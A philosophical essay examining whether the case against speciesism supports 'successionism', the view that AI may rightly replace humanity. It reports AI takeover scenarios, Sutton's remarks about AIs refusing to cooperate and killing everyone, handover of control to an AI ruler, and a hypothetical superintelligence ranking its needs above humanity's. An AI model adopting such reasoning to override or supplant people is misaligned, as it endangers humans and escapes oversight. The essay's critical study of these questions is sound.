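# Does the argument against speciesism apply to AI replacing humans?

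## The charge of speciesism against people who want a human future

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. The word comes from campaigners against the mistreatment of animals, who use it for the attitude that lets people do to a pig or a monkey what they would never do to a human who could suffer as much. Over the past decade, some people who expect artificial intelligence to overtake humanity have applied the word to people who would rather it did not. They say that wanting the future to belong to humans is another case of favouring one's own kind for no good reason. Whether the argument against speciesism supports this charge depends on what Richard Ryder and Peter Singer, who made the argument famous, were arguing against, and on what the people now making the charge want.

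### Where the word came from

Ryder was working as a clinical psychologist at a hospital in Oxford in 1970 when he thought of the word "speciesism" in the bath. According to Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, Ryder thought that the movements of the 1960s had taken up the causes of women, race and class but left out animals. He wrote a leaflet of about 400 words and passed it around Oxford. Ryder (2020), in *Speciesism*, recalls that the leaflet asked, among other things, why we draw an almost total moral distinction between humans and other animals when scientists since Darwin have agreed that there is no essential biological one. It also asked whether the offspring would go in a cage or a cradle if a laboratory managed to cross a gorilla with a professor of biology. If the Abominable Snowman turned out to be the last surviving Neanderthal, Ryder asked, would we offer him a seat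 at the United Nations or put electrodes in his brain?

In a 1971 essay, Ryder drew the parallel with racism that the word "speciesism" was meant to suggest. He wrote that race and species are both vague categories based largely on physical appearance, and that if it is wrong to inflict suffering on innocent humans, then consistency makes it wrong to inflict it on innocent individuals of other species. Singer, then a philosophy graduate student at Oxford, sought Ryder out and invited him to co-write a book, but Ryder declined. Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) credited Ryder with the word and made it famous. It called speciesism "a prejudice or attitude of bias" that favors the interests of one's own species over those of other species. Singer and Ryder were objecting to factory farming and animal experiments, both widespread by then. Singer argued against these practices using the principle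 of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests equal weight no matter who has them.

"Speciesism" has more than one meaning. Ryder allows a broad sense, the belief that humans are inherently superior and so hold privileges that other sentient animals lack, and a narrow sense, in which the difference of species is the only justification. (A sentient being can have experiences that feel good or bad.) Hopster reads Singer's definition as covering only *unjust* favouring. If injustice is part of the meaning, we have to show that a preference is unjust before we can show that it is speciesist, so calling it speciesist adds nothing to the case against it. It is clearer to use the word for giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, and to argue separately about whether doing so is wrong.

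Ryder later considers a case close to that of AI when he asks how we would treat visitors from outer space, who might be highly intelligent, autonomous and of another species. He doubts that any of these traits should affect their moral status, and says that what counts is suffering.

### Page, Musk and the word "specieist"

The charge of speciesism entered the debate about AI at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party, held at a resort in Napa Valley, California, in July 2015. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had a long argument there with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder and then chief executive of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, describes the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017) and gives the date as 18 July. By his account, Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital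 minds be free and don't stop or enslave them, and that life can spread through the galaxy only in digital form. Musk kept asking how Page could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, and at times Page answered by calling him "specieist".

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who interviewed two of the guests for *Ego, fear and money*, add that Page expected humans to merge with machines eventually, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, quotes a Business Insider version in which Musk's reply began "Well, yes, I am pro-human". The two men stopped speaking soon afterwards. Accounts differ on the date. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's birthday in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Tegmark was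 there and names the day, which gives his account considerable weight.

In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the laboratory he co-founded in 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". This is Musk's own account of his motives, which were in dispute in the case.

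Accounts differ on what Page meant by "specieist". Tegmark explains it as someone who treats certain life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon. For Metz and colleagues, it is someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. A person who gives a conscious machine every consideration that a human gets, but still hopes that the distant future has humans in it, is a specieist only by Metz and colleagues' definition.

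Tegmark recalls that over dinner the same evening, they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, and Page called the issue a red herring. That conflicts with Ryder's view that a being's capacity to suffer is the whole reason to care how anyone treats it.

### Successionism and its motives

Successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place. In the Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel writes that successionists regard AI as our rightful heir. They think it wrong to restrain AIs, or even to align them with human values, because AIs could become our moral superiors. Successionists would hand over the world to AI even if humans then went extinct. Samuel opposes the view, and the article's subtitle calls for a new humanism before the successionists win.

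The view has quickly gained public advocates. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. About 100 people attended one meeting, in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), which summarises a Wired report. A later meeting took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel recounts that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told that audience AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella congratulated him on his courage in entering "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree. With this joke, Faggella conceded that most people elsewhere would side with Carson. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence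 to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans.

Some successionists care most about welfare. If what matters is how much happiness the future holds, and machines could be happier than people, or happy in far greater numbers on the same energy and materials, then the resources that keep humans going could do more good elsewhere. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom defend the factual premise in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They argue that digital minds might get far more benefit than humans from each unit of resources in several ways, of which population size is only one, and that having several routes to this result makes it likelier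 that at least one comes true. Their paper is about sharing the world with digital minds, but the philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that humanity should bring about its own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources.

The better-known successionists mostly talk about intelligence, complexity or power instead. Richard Sutton has asked why AI should not become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025 for work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). He compares AIs to children, whom no decent parent would fit with an off switch. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay whose author asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. His answer began, "I don't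 think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes under the name Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for speeding up technology. He argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, and that futures in which it does so are exponentially more likely. In his view, e/acc exists partly to help this process along. The movement's website declared "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Faggella uses the term "potentia". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) tentatively interprets this as a kind of spark of life that gives us a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella has described the successor he hopes for as standing "above man as man is above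 rodents".

Happiness plays little part in these arguments. A universe full of brilliant machines that felt nothing might fully meet Verdon's thermodynamic standard, but someone who cares about welfare would value it no more than an empty one. This difference also affects who can fairly call others "speciesist". Ryder coined the word to stop people from ranking creatures by traits such as intelligence and then neglecting the suffering of those ranked lower, and Faggella's comparison with rodents is that kind of ranking. A successionist who cares about welfare can at least claim to be extending Ryder's concern to new kinds of beings.

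In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why successionist ideas spread, Jan Kulveit observes that "don't be speciesist" draws on intuitions people developed in fighting racism and recasts the defence of humanity as bigotry against digital minds. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly explains its appeal. An idea can spread for bad reasons and still be true, so the charge still needs a direct answer.

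### What "replacement" can mean

People who argue about replacement often have different events in mind. In the most violent, AIs kill living humans or deprive them of what they need to live. Alexander asks readers to imagine an alien fleet coming to exterminate humanity and seize the Earth. The aliens are conscious, more advanced than we are and full of hopes of their own. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. In response to the charge that this would be speciesist, Alexander asks whether a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out his people would have been a racist. He bases his position on the right to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept successors who did not come by force.

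Replacement need not involve force, though. Humans might have fewer and fewer children, and eventually none, while people or machines create AIs. Every human alive during that time would live out a normal life. In the optimistic half of his essay, Alexander sketches several futures, including one where humans die out in roughly this way while AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember them fondly.

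In the same sketch he allows that humans might instead stay on Earth. They would then share a world in which AIs hold nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom explain how this could happen without violating anyone's rights. If AIs gain far more from each resource, they could have the stronger moral claim to public aid, land and other scarce goods, and the human share would shrink.

Finally, humans might survive but give up control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He does not prefer this outcome, but he thinks it much better than everyone dying. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should transfer ultimate control of its future to such an AI. He reports that Amodei, the chief executive of the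 AI company Anthropic, had just rejected the idea for himself and his company, but Williams thinks Amodei's own writing suggests otherwise.

People can lose control in several ways, not all of them chosen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control by degrees, and without any AI gaining it. The paper also summarises earlier work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes between domination, where AIs exercise power over people, incapacitation, where AIs undermine people's ability to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where AIs play the main part in deciding humanity's future. People who willingly handed control to a kind AI ruler would be disenfranchised, but might not be dominated or incapacitated.

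These differences make it easy to defend one claim and then rely on another. Kulveit complains that successionists, when challenged, defend only the modest claim that some succession might someday be desirable, but otherwise argue as if the successions likely to happen by default were good. Even if humans may rightly choose to have no more children, that does not justify killing the people who already exist.

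The term "successionism" leaves out people who reject AI successors but still want something other than humans to run the future. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026) that many people in Silicon Valley hold this view. They want to become the successors themselves, by altering their bodies, merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. The investor Peter Thiel may be an example. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres recalls an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length over whether the human race should survive, said yes, then said how radically he wants technology to transform it.

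Some who hope for such a transformation expect ordinary humans to live on beside the new beings. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it wholly implausible, because the new beings would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. A person who doubts that prediction can sincerely hold the coexistence view. But Torres is right that "a human future" is ambiguous. Someone who wants a future with uploaded humans living in space and no independent AIs does not object to minds that run on silicon. That person favours beings descended from humans, and it is not obvious that "speciesist" is the right word for this preference.

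### The transfer argument

Page's insult was one word long. Spelled out, it becomes an inference from the wrongness of discounting interests by species to the wrongness of preferring a human future, and "the transfer argument" is a convenient name for it:

1. It is wrong to give a being's interests less weight because of its species.
2. What a being is made of, and whether it was born or built, matters no more in this respect than its species does.
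3. Some of the AIs that could inherit the future would have interests.
4. To prefer a human future to an AI future is to give those AIs' interests less weight because they are not human. **(The premise in dispute.)**
5. Therefore it is wrong to prefer a human future to an AI future.

Premise 1 is the principle from animal ethics, and anyone who rejects it has no reason to worry about the rest. Premise 2 extends the principle beyond biology, a step Ryder's remarks about aliens already suggest. Premise 3 is open to real doubt. Alexander, for example, worries that only a small subset of the systems capable of outcompeting us might be conscious. But the argument requires only that some possible AIs would be sentient, which many defenders of a human future will grant. Even if every premise holds, the argument doesn't establish successionism, because it rules out a preference for humans without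 giving any reason to prefer machines.

Premise 4 combines two claims, that the preference discounts the interests of AIs and that it does so because they are not human. The second claim will be true of only some people. Alexander's resistance to the alien fleet, for instance, rests on rights that he would presumably grant to the aliens too.

The claim about discounting is harder to assess because most of the AIs in question do not exist. If humanity keeps the future for itself, they never will, so they will have no interests to discount. Some philosophers therefore reply that the transfer argument makes a category error, because it uses a rule for weighing interests to decide which beings to create. Their opponents answer that a preference about who comes to exist can be as prejudiced as a preference among existing beings.

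## What equal consideration of interests does, and what it leaves open

Premise 1 of the transfer argument is Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, so how far the argument can go depends on what that principle requires. The encyclopedia entry *Equal consideration of interests* quotes Singer's formulation from *Practical Ethics*, that we give equal weight to "the like interests of all those affected by our actions". We can treat this as a procedure that takes a list of the beings a choice would affect, along with each being's interests and how strong they are, and assigns a weight to every interest. The weight may depend on the strength of the interest, but never on the species of the being that has it.

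According to Jaquet in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, something is in a being's interest if it adds to that being's well-being, and two interests are equal if they add the same amount. In his example, Hugh, a human, likes listening to Chopin, and Pete, a pig, likes wallowing in mud. If the music does Hugh as much good as the mud does Pete, their interests are equal, however different the pleasures are.

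Equal consideration applies only to sentient beings, because only they have interests. Singer (1986) argues in *All Animals Are Equal* that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, since nothing we do to a stone can affect its welfare. Tormenting a mouse makes it suffer, so a mouse has an interest in being left alone. Researchers are still studying how consciousness, welfare and moral standing fit together, a topic the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed with 80,000 Hours in December 2025. Most of what follows relies only on Singer's simpler claim that without sentience there are no interests to weigh.

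### Equal pains

Suppose a human and a pig are both in pain, each at a strength of 10 on some common scale, and there is one dose of a painkiller that would work equally well on either. Equal consideration gives the two pains the same weight, so the pains give us no reason to treat the human first. If the pig's pain rises to 12, the pig should get the dose, other things being equal. Someone who counts pig pain at a tenth of its strength will give the dose to the human until the pig's pain passes 100. Singer describes this pattern when he writes that the speciesist lets the interests of his own species override "the greater interests of members of other species". The exact numbers are only for convenience, since Singer asks for only rough comparisons.

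To test whether such a rule is species-neutral, we can take a case involving a human and a pig and swap their species labels, leaving everything else the same, including how much pain each is in. The rule is species-neutral if the swap doesn't change which individual it favours. "Treat whoever is in more pain" passes this test, but "treat the human" fails. We swap only the labels of the individuals affected by the decision. If we also relabelled the person deciding, "favour your own species" would pass, because a pig who followed it would favour pigs.

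Equal consideration can require different treatment and different rights for different beings. In the version of *All Animals Are Equal* that opens *Animal Liberation*, Singer writes that concern for children growing up in America would require us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may only require leaving them with other pigs where there is enough food and room to run. A pig can't vote, so giving it a right to vote makes no more sense than giving a man a right to an abortion. In the painkiller case, the human might also want an explanation of what is wrong, which would be of no use to the pig.

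The principle also does not imply that all lives are equally valuable. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer considers a dam that would flood a river valley and drown or starve most of the animals there. He gives their suffering as much weight as the same amount of human suffering. But humans can look ahead and make plans, so one can, without species bias, regard the death of an animal that cannot do this as less significant than a human death. Singer still thinks the animals' deaths should count for a great deal, because each animal loses all its future experiences.

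This judgment about death passes the label-swapping test only if we apply it consistently. If foresight makes death worse, it does so for any pig that has it, and a human who lacks it loses less by dying. Singer points out in *All Animals Are Equal* that anyone who takes this view has to accept that killing a human infant is less serious than killing some of the higher mammals. Many people will find that hard to accept. But the view shows how a species-neutral rule can favour most humans over most animals when lives are at stake. A person could therefore rank human lives above the lives of some AIs without prejudice against machines, though by the same rule they would have to rank an AI above us if it had more to lose.

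Equal consideration works best when the interests are of the same kind. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, gives the example of two animals in a famine, whose interests in not starving should count equally even though they need different food. He also argues that culture may have changed human interests so much that many differ in kind from those of other animals, in which case it is unclear what equal consideration would mean. The problem could be worse with AIs. Pigs have nerves like ours and share a long ancestry with us, so we can make a decent guess at how bad a burn is for a pig. It is much harder to guess how much it would matter to a sentient AI to keep running or to avoid having its memory erased.

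Philosophers also dispute whether Singer has given good enough reasons for the principle, but the transfer argument assumes it, and the more urgent question here is what follows if it is true.

### Horta's definition

The philosopher Oscar Horta defines speciesism as the unjustified unfavourable treatment or consideration of beings that do not belong to a certain species, or that people do not classify as belonging to it. Singer's principle is about how much weight interests get. Horta's definition is wider because it also covers how we treat beings, and it applies to favouring dogs over pigs as much as to favouring humans over dogs. It is narrower in one way, because the treatment has to be unjustified. If there were a good reason to put humans first, doing so would not be speciesist by Horta's definition, so Page's insult could not by itself count against Musk's preference.

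But Horta's account also helps the people who make the charge, because he argues that discrimination does not require harm. Donors who give to both Europe and Africa, but give more to Europeans because they think lighter-skinned people matter more, are racist even though their gifts leave the Africans better off. A vegan who never hurts an animal, but gives only to human causes because she thinks we should help our own species first, is a speciesist. Horta even argues that someone who, out of contempt, wants certain individuals to be treated worse discriminates against them by regarding them that way, even if she never gets the chance to meet them.

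If an attitude can be discriminatory without harming anyone, then a preference for a human future could still be discriminatory even if it harms no AI. But in each of Horta's examples, someone regards existing individuals as mattering less, such as the Africans or the animals the vegan ignores. Horta argues that we would have to give artificial beings equal consideration *if* they existed in the future.

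### Does it matter that an AI is not a species?

Species is a biological category, so an AI does not belong to one. When someone calls a preference for humans over AIs "speciesist", they must therefore be objecting to discounting interests because of what a being is made of or how it came to exist. Premise 2 of the transfer argument extends the argument to AIs by holding that material and origin are no more relevant than species.

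Many people who reject speciesism accept that step. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), Bostrom wrote that "Substrate is morally irrelevant", meaning that it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on silicon or biological tissue, as long as this doesn't affect how it functions or its consciousness. He compared prejudice in favour of carbon to racism. Under a separate principle, being designed by somebody does not lower a being's moral status.

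Founders of the campaign against speciesism have also accepted that moral concern could extend to machines. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes Ryder in 1992 extending rights to all individuals who can feel pain, including "the artificial machines of the future". In Project Syndicate's *Rights for Robots?*, Singer and Agata Sagan worried that people might mistreat conscious robots on a large scale if they did not recognise them as having interests. In a video for the website Big Think, Singer says that a robot with a pig's level of awareness should have the rights of a pig (which, he adds, we violate on a massive scale), and that a robot at our level should have the same rights as we do. He sees no justification for denying it those rights on the grounds that we are biological and it is not.

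Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if an AI resembled us in every morally relevant way, our duties to it would be about as strong as our duties to other humans. They say that creating the AI would not weaken these duties and would probably give us extra ones, like those of a parent to a child.

The argument against speciesism seems to apply beyond differences of species. Singer draws the line at sentience because a being that can suffer has something at stake, and this reason applies equally to a suffering machine. We can run the label-swapping test with "born" and "built", or "carbon" and "silicon", as well as with "human" and "pig". Jaquet objects to speciesism because it discriminates by a merely biological property, one that, like skin colour, implies nothing about a being's mind. A machine has no biology, so we would have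 to widen this to merely physical properties, which looks harmless. Jaquet borrows an example from the philosopher James Rachels, in which pupils abuse a teacher from Mars because his body is alien, though his mind is human. Their behaviour would be no better if his body were metal.

The change of material does matter to the evidence, though. Bostrom's claim applies only if the material makes no difference to consciousness, and nobody knows whether that is true. Swapping "carbon" and "silicon" while holding everything else fixed assumes that the feelings can stay fixed too. A person who gives a machine's cries less weight than a pig's squeals because she doubts that the machine can feel pain is doubting that an interest exists, not discounting one.

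It also helps to distinguish objections to an AI's material from objections to its origin. Someone who wants uploaded humans, but not independent AIs, to inherit the future objects only to the origin.

### The category-error objection

So far, every interest has belonged to someone who exists. The category-error objection concerns beings who may never exist.

Suppose a government can give an empty valley either to human settlers, who will raise families there, or to a company that will fill it with sentient machines. It chooses the settlers, and nobody builds the machines. Did the government discount the machines' interests?

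We can apply Singer's procedure to the decision. We count the interests of the settlers, the company's owners, the neighbours and any animals living in the valley. The machines that the government decided against have no interests to count, because they never wanted or felt anything and never will. This is different from giving their interests zero weight, as a speciesist does when he ignores the suffering of an animal that exists. Singer denied that a stone has interests because nothing we do can make any difference to its welfare, and that reason applies even more clearly to machines that were never built.

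The objection is that premise 4 of the transfer argument treats a choice about who will have interests as a choice about how much someone's interests count. To discount an interest is to give it less weight than its strength deserves. Every interest belongs to some being, and a being that never exists never has interests, so deciding not to create it does not discount any interest of its own, whatever the reason for the decision. If speciesism means discounting interests by species, then preferring that humans rather than AIs come to exist cannot be speciesist.

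Singer's wording fits this. He describes racism as giving extra weight to the interests of one's own race when there is "a clash" between its interests and another's, and a clash requires two parties. In his Big Think video, he expects us to extend moral concern to robots "once we've actually created beings" with feelings like ours. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare our duties to AIs with a parent's duties to a child, and parents don't have those duties to children they decide not to have.

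Bostrom comes close to making the objection himself. Immediately after stating the principle about substrate, he distinguishes actual beings from potential ones, which do not exist now and never will unless we create them. He holds that the interests of existing persons should guide the creation of new beings, and that a potential being joins the moral community if it becomes actual. So although he compared prejudice about substrate to racism, he did not infer from this that machines have a claim to be created.

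Future beings can still matter under this objection. Bostrom notes that we have a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm someone who comes into existence tomorrow, since that person will have real interests. Likewise, if sentient AIs are certain to exist in 2100 whatever we do, we should count their interests now. The objection applies only to beings whose existence depends on our choice, and only if we choose not to create them.

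The same reasoning applies to both sides. If the government had given the valley to the machines, the settlers' great-grandchildren would never have existed, and they would have had no complaint either. A successionist who hopes for a world of AIs does not discount the interests of humans who will never be born. Living humans are in a very different position because they already have interests.

### A strong version and a weak version

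The category-error objection has two versions. The strong version is that the argument against speciesism has no bearing on whom we create. If this is right, the transfer argument fails when applied to possible beings. The weak version is that the argument against speciesism may have some bearing but cannot settle the matter without another principle. If only the weak version is right, the transfer argument is incomplete, and someone might be able to repair it by adding a premise about the value of creating new lives.

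The strong version needs careful wording. Suppose a company wants workers for a job that will make their lives miserable. It could create humans or sentient machines, and it picks machines because it thinks their misery matters less. That is a decision about whom to create, and discounting misery because of what the sufferer is made of plainly corrupts it, since the machines will exist and suffer. Horta argues that the reasons for giving animals moral consideration would also compel us to prevent futures in which artificial beings suffer. A defender of the strong version can reply that the company's mistake is in how it treats beings who will exist once it has chosen. That reply is fair, but it narrows the strong version to the claim that no one commits speciesism by deciding not to create a being.

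Even that narrower claim is open to challenge, because we can apply the label-swapping test to rules about creation. "Create humans and never machines, however good the machines' lives would be" fails it. If failing the test is always a fault, then the argument against speciesism does apply to creation, and it counts against some preferences for a human future. But it isn't clear that a rule about creation has to pass. In the painkiller case, a rule that failed the test treated the pig unfairly, whereas a government that decides against creating the machines treats nobody unfairly. A critic therefore needs another explanation of why failing the test is wrong. Horta's view that discrimination can lie in a person's attitude might provide one, if it extends to beings who never exist.

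The weak version is much easier to defend. Suppose one rule is to create whichever beings would have the best lives, and another is to create nobody unless someone who already exists would benefit. These rules can give opposite answers about the valley, but neither mentions species or material, and both pass the label-swapping test. Species-neutrality therefore provides no basis for choosing between them, and giving equal weight to the interests within each possible future does not determine how to compare one population with another.

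Bostrom's list illustrates this, because he needs further principles to deal with creation, including one against creating a person whose life is expected to be not worth living. Another gives creators some reason to choose, among the beings they could create, the one with the best prospects in life. If substrate is also irrelevant, they have some reason to create a happy machine rather than a less happy human, provided the choice makes no difference to anyone else. This is an argument for preferring some AIs to some humans. But it depends mostly on the preference for creating better lives, which a person can reject without discounting anyone's interests.

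To refute the weak version, someone would have to derive an answer about creation from equal consideration alone. The obvious way is to count a being as affected by the choice that would bring it into existence, and to weigh the interests it would have even if it never exists. The machines in the valley would then have a claim, but so would every child that any couple might have conceived and didn't. Singer uses a similar consequence against people who think that an infant's potential entitles it to special protection. If potential counted in that way, he argues, even contraception and abstinence might be wrong. Someone could accept that possible beings have such claims, but that is a large and controversial view, and it goes well beyond the principle that like interests deserve like weight.

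Singer does, however, consider possible beings in animal ethics. In *Taking Life*, he asks whether the fact that millions of animals would never exist if nobody ate them could justify eating meat (Singer, 2011). This defense of eating meat relies on the good of bringing animals into existence, much as some successionists rely on the good of bringing AIs into existence.

The next sections test both versions of the objection. They start with the interests of living humans and any AIs that are already sentient, which count under either version.

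## Beings who already exist: living humans and sentient AIs

If any AIs already have feelings, their interests could conflict with those of the eight billion humans alive now. We can ask what equal consideration requires in such conflicts without also asking who should come to exist.

### What living people stand to lose

Most people want to stay alive, and in *Practical Ethics* Singer explains why this matters so much. A self-aware being sees itself as existing over time, so it can want things for its future, such as finishing its studies, having children or simply going on living. An animal that is conscious but not self-aware has no such wants, and Singer thinks its death just ends its experiences, much as its birth began them. When a self-aware being dies, its desires for the years ahead go unfulfilled, and the birth of someone else does not make up for that. This reasoning does not depend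 on species. If AIs killed humanity and then lived happily, their existence would not make up for the eight billion human lives lost.

Singer does not treat this as an absolute ban on killing. In a reply to critics (National Humanities Center, 2011), he agrees that benefits can outweigh such a loss. He claims only that creating another being with an equally good life is not enough. A successionist who expects AIs to have lives a thousand times better than ours could argue that the gain would be large enough, but that argument needs a further premise about the value of creating good lives.

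AIs could also take our place without killing anyone. Someone who has spent twenty years learning to design bridges wants to design them, and someone who campaigns for a new law wants people like her to have a say in the law. Under a benevolent AI ruler, both might live comfortably and still lose much of what they cared about. These interests count morally, though they are usually weaker than the interest in staying alive, and a comfortable life might make up for the loss of some of them.

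If humanity dwindled because people chose to have no more children, nobody's interest in having children would suffer. It would be different if people wanted children but could not afford them. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom describe one way this could happen. If companies can copy digital workers cheaply, competition may push wages down to what it costs to run a machine, which could be too little for a human to live on. Extinction could then be gradual and nonviolent and still deprive people of children they very much wanted. These would-be parents already exist, so we can count their interests without deciding whether unconceived children have any claim on us.

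Many people also want there to be humans long after their own deaths. Whether replacement harms them by defeating this wish depends on what well-being is. If well-being consists only of pleasant experiences, a woman who dies expecting humanity to last loses nothing when it ends a century later. If well-being includes getting what one wants, humanity's end can be bad for her even though she never learns of it. In that case, equal consideration means giving her wish the same weight as any other wish of the same strength, including Faggella's wish for a worthy successor. A critic might say that her wish deserves less weight because it is a prejudice, like a racist's wish that only his race survive, but the critic would have to show that it is a prejudice.

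Equal consideration gives human interests full but not extra weight. A person who objects when an AI threatens to kill her, or outbids her for land and food, can accept that an AI in her position would have the same objection. Living people's interests can also favor building AIs. Someone with an incurable disease, for example, may have more to hope for from advanced AI than to fear from it.

### Intelligence as a title to succeed

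Sutton has asked an audience to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill us all, and to consider whether that would be so bad. He said that we had succeeded many predecessors, and that it was arrogant to think our form should live forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

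The argument against speciesism does not support successionists who think greater intelligence entitles AIs to take our place. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer argues that the claim to equality cannot depend on intelligence, moral capacity or strength, because people differ in all of these. If it did, we would have to give up on human equality. He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the property or persons of others". Singer then asks how intelligence could entitle humans to exploit other animals if it does not entitle one human to use another.

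The argument works just as well when an AI takes the human's place and a human takes the animal's. Faggella hopes for a successor that stands as far above us as we stand above rodents. By Singer's reasoning, such an AI would have to give our interests the same weight as its own similar interests, which is far more weight than most people now give to those of rodents. Sutton's remark about predecessors does not justify replacing humans either, because humans could have displaced other species and still have wronged them.

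Sutton might answer that he only doubts the outcome would be a disaster and claims no right for the AIs. But an outcome in which billions of people die against their will is very bad by any count that includes their interests, and only something of enormous value could offset it. Intelligence alone doesn't have that value, since a brilliant machine might feel nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is a real danger. In a parable by Soares, a superintelligence kills everyone and fills galaxies with endlessly varied puppet shows that nobody watches or enjoys. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and would like humanity to build minds greater than ours someday. They also call wiping out humanity a grotesque tragedy in its own right, which is consistent with those views.

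### Ranking lives by their capacities

Singer, however, thinks a being's death matters more if the being can plan ahead. In the reply to critics from the National Humanities Center, he says that painlessly killing an animal that anticipates its future to some extent is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer-term view of its own future.

A scale of this kind might not stop at humans. A sentient AI could remember everything that has happened to it, have detailed plans for the next thousand years, and care about them as much as any person cares about a career or a family. It would have a clearer and longer view of its future than we have of ours. If a person's death is worse than a mouse's for this reason, the AI's death might be worse than a person's.

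People often defend putting humans first by citing our sophisticated psychology. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on animal and artificial minds, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ask whether, by that reasoning, future AIs might deserve much more weight than we do. They find it "suspiciously self-serving" to put the threshold for the highest status just below ourselves and then deny that anything could rank higher. They agree that several common views about moral standing threaten humanity's priority, but they disagree about how to respond. One is tempted to accept that we do not deserve the priority we usually get, while the other would rather reject or qualify the principles that lead to that conclusion.

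One argument for a threshold is that we do not usually think it worse to murder a woman with a forty-year plan than a man who lives from day to day, provided both want to go on living. This suggests that what matters is being able to value one's own future at all, and that extra foresight adds little or nothing. Such a threshold is species-neutral, because an AI or a chimpanzee that met it would get the same protection as a human. But it fits poorly with Singer's remark about clearer and more long-term views, which seems to rank the woman's life above the man's. Someone who wants to keep a sliding scale for animals but drop it for people and AIs needs a reason for treating them differently.

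Even if the scale is right, it justifies less than a successionist might hope. Suppose a fire threatens both a person and a computer running a sentient AI, and a rescuer can save only one. The ranking may favour the AI, but it does not follow that the AI may kill the person to get a faster processor, or that its minor interests count for more than her major ones. The AI may also have less to lose than its abilities suggest. If it backed itself up an hour ago, it may lose only an hour of memories, while the person would lose everything. Shulman and Bostrom point out, though, that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is the same person or a new one. If it is a new one, restoring the backup would not save the original AI.

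Having more to lose is also different from counting for more. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being whose interests deserve more weight than a human's because of its higher moral status, even when those interests are no stronger. They cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who thinks that the same amount of suffering matters more in a being with greater psychological capacities. Equal consideration rules this out, whatever other mental capacities the AI has.

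*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. Under one of them, which Van Belle also calls "speciesism", species with lower levels of sentience get fewer rights and resources, so the AI puts its own needs above ours. Van Belle has high confidence in this principle but acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence for anything on the list. The label fits to the extent that the AI gives our interests less weight than its own similar interests, and anyone who condemns that attitude in humans has to condemn it in AIs too.

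### Sharing with beings who gain more

Equal consideration still allows another kind of superior claim, one based on how much a being would benefit. A super-beneficiary gains far more welfare from a given resource than a human does. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much more from any sacrifice than the victims lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Jeremy Bentham's rule that each is to count for one and none for more than one, which Singer adopts, does not prevent this result, because the monster has more to gain even when it counts for only one.

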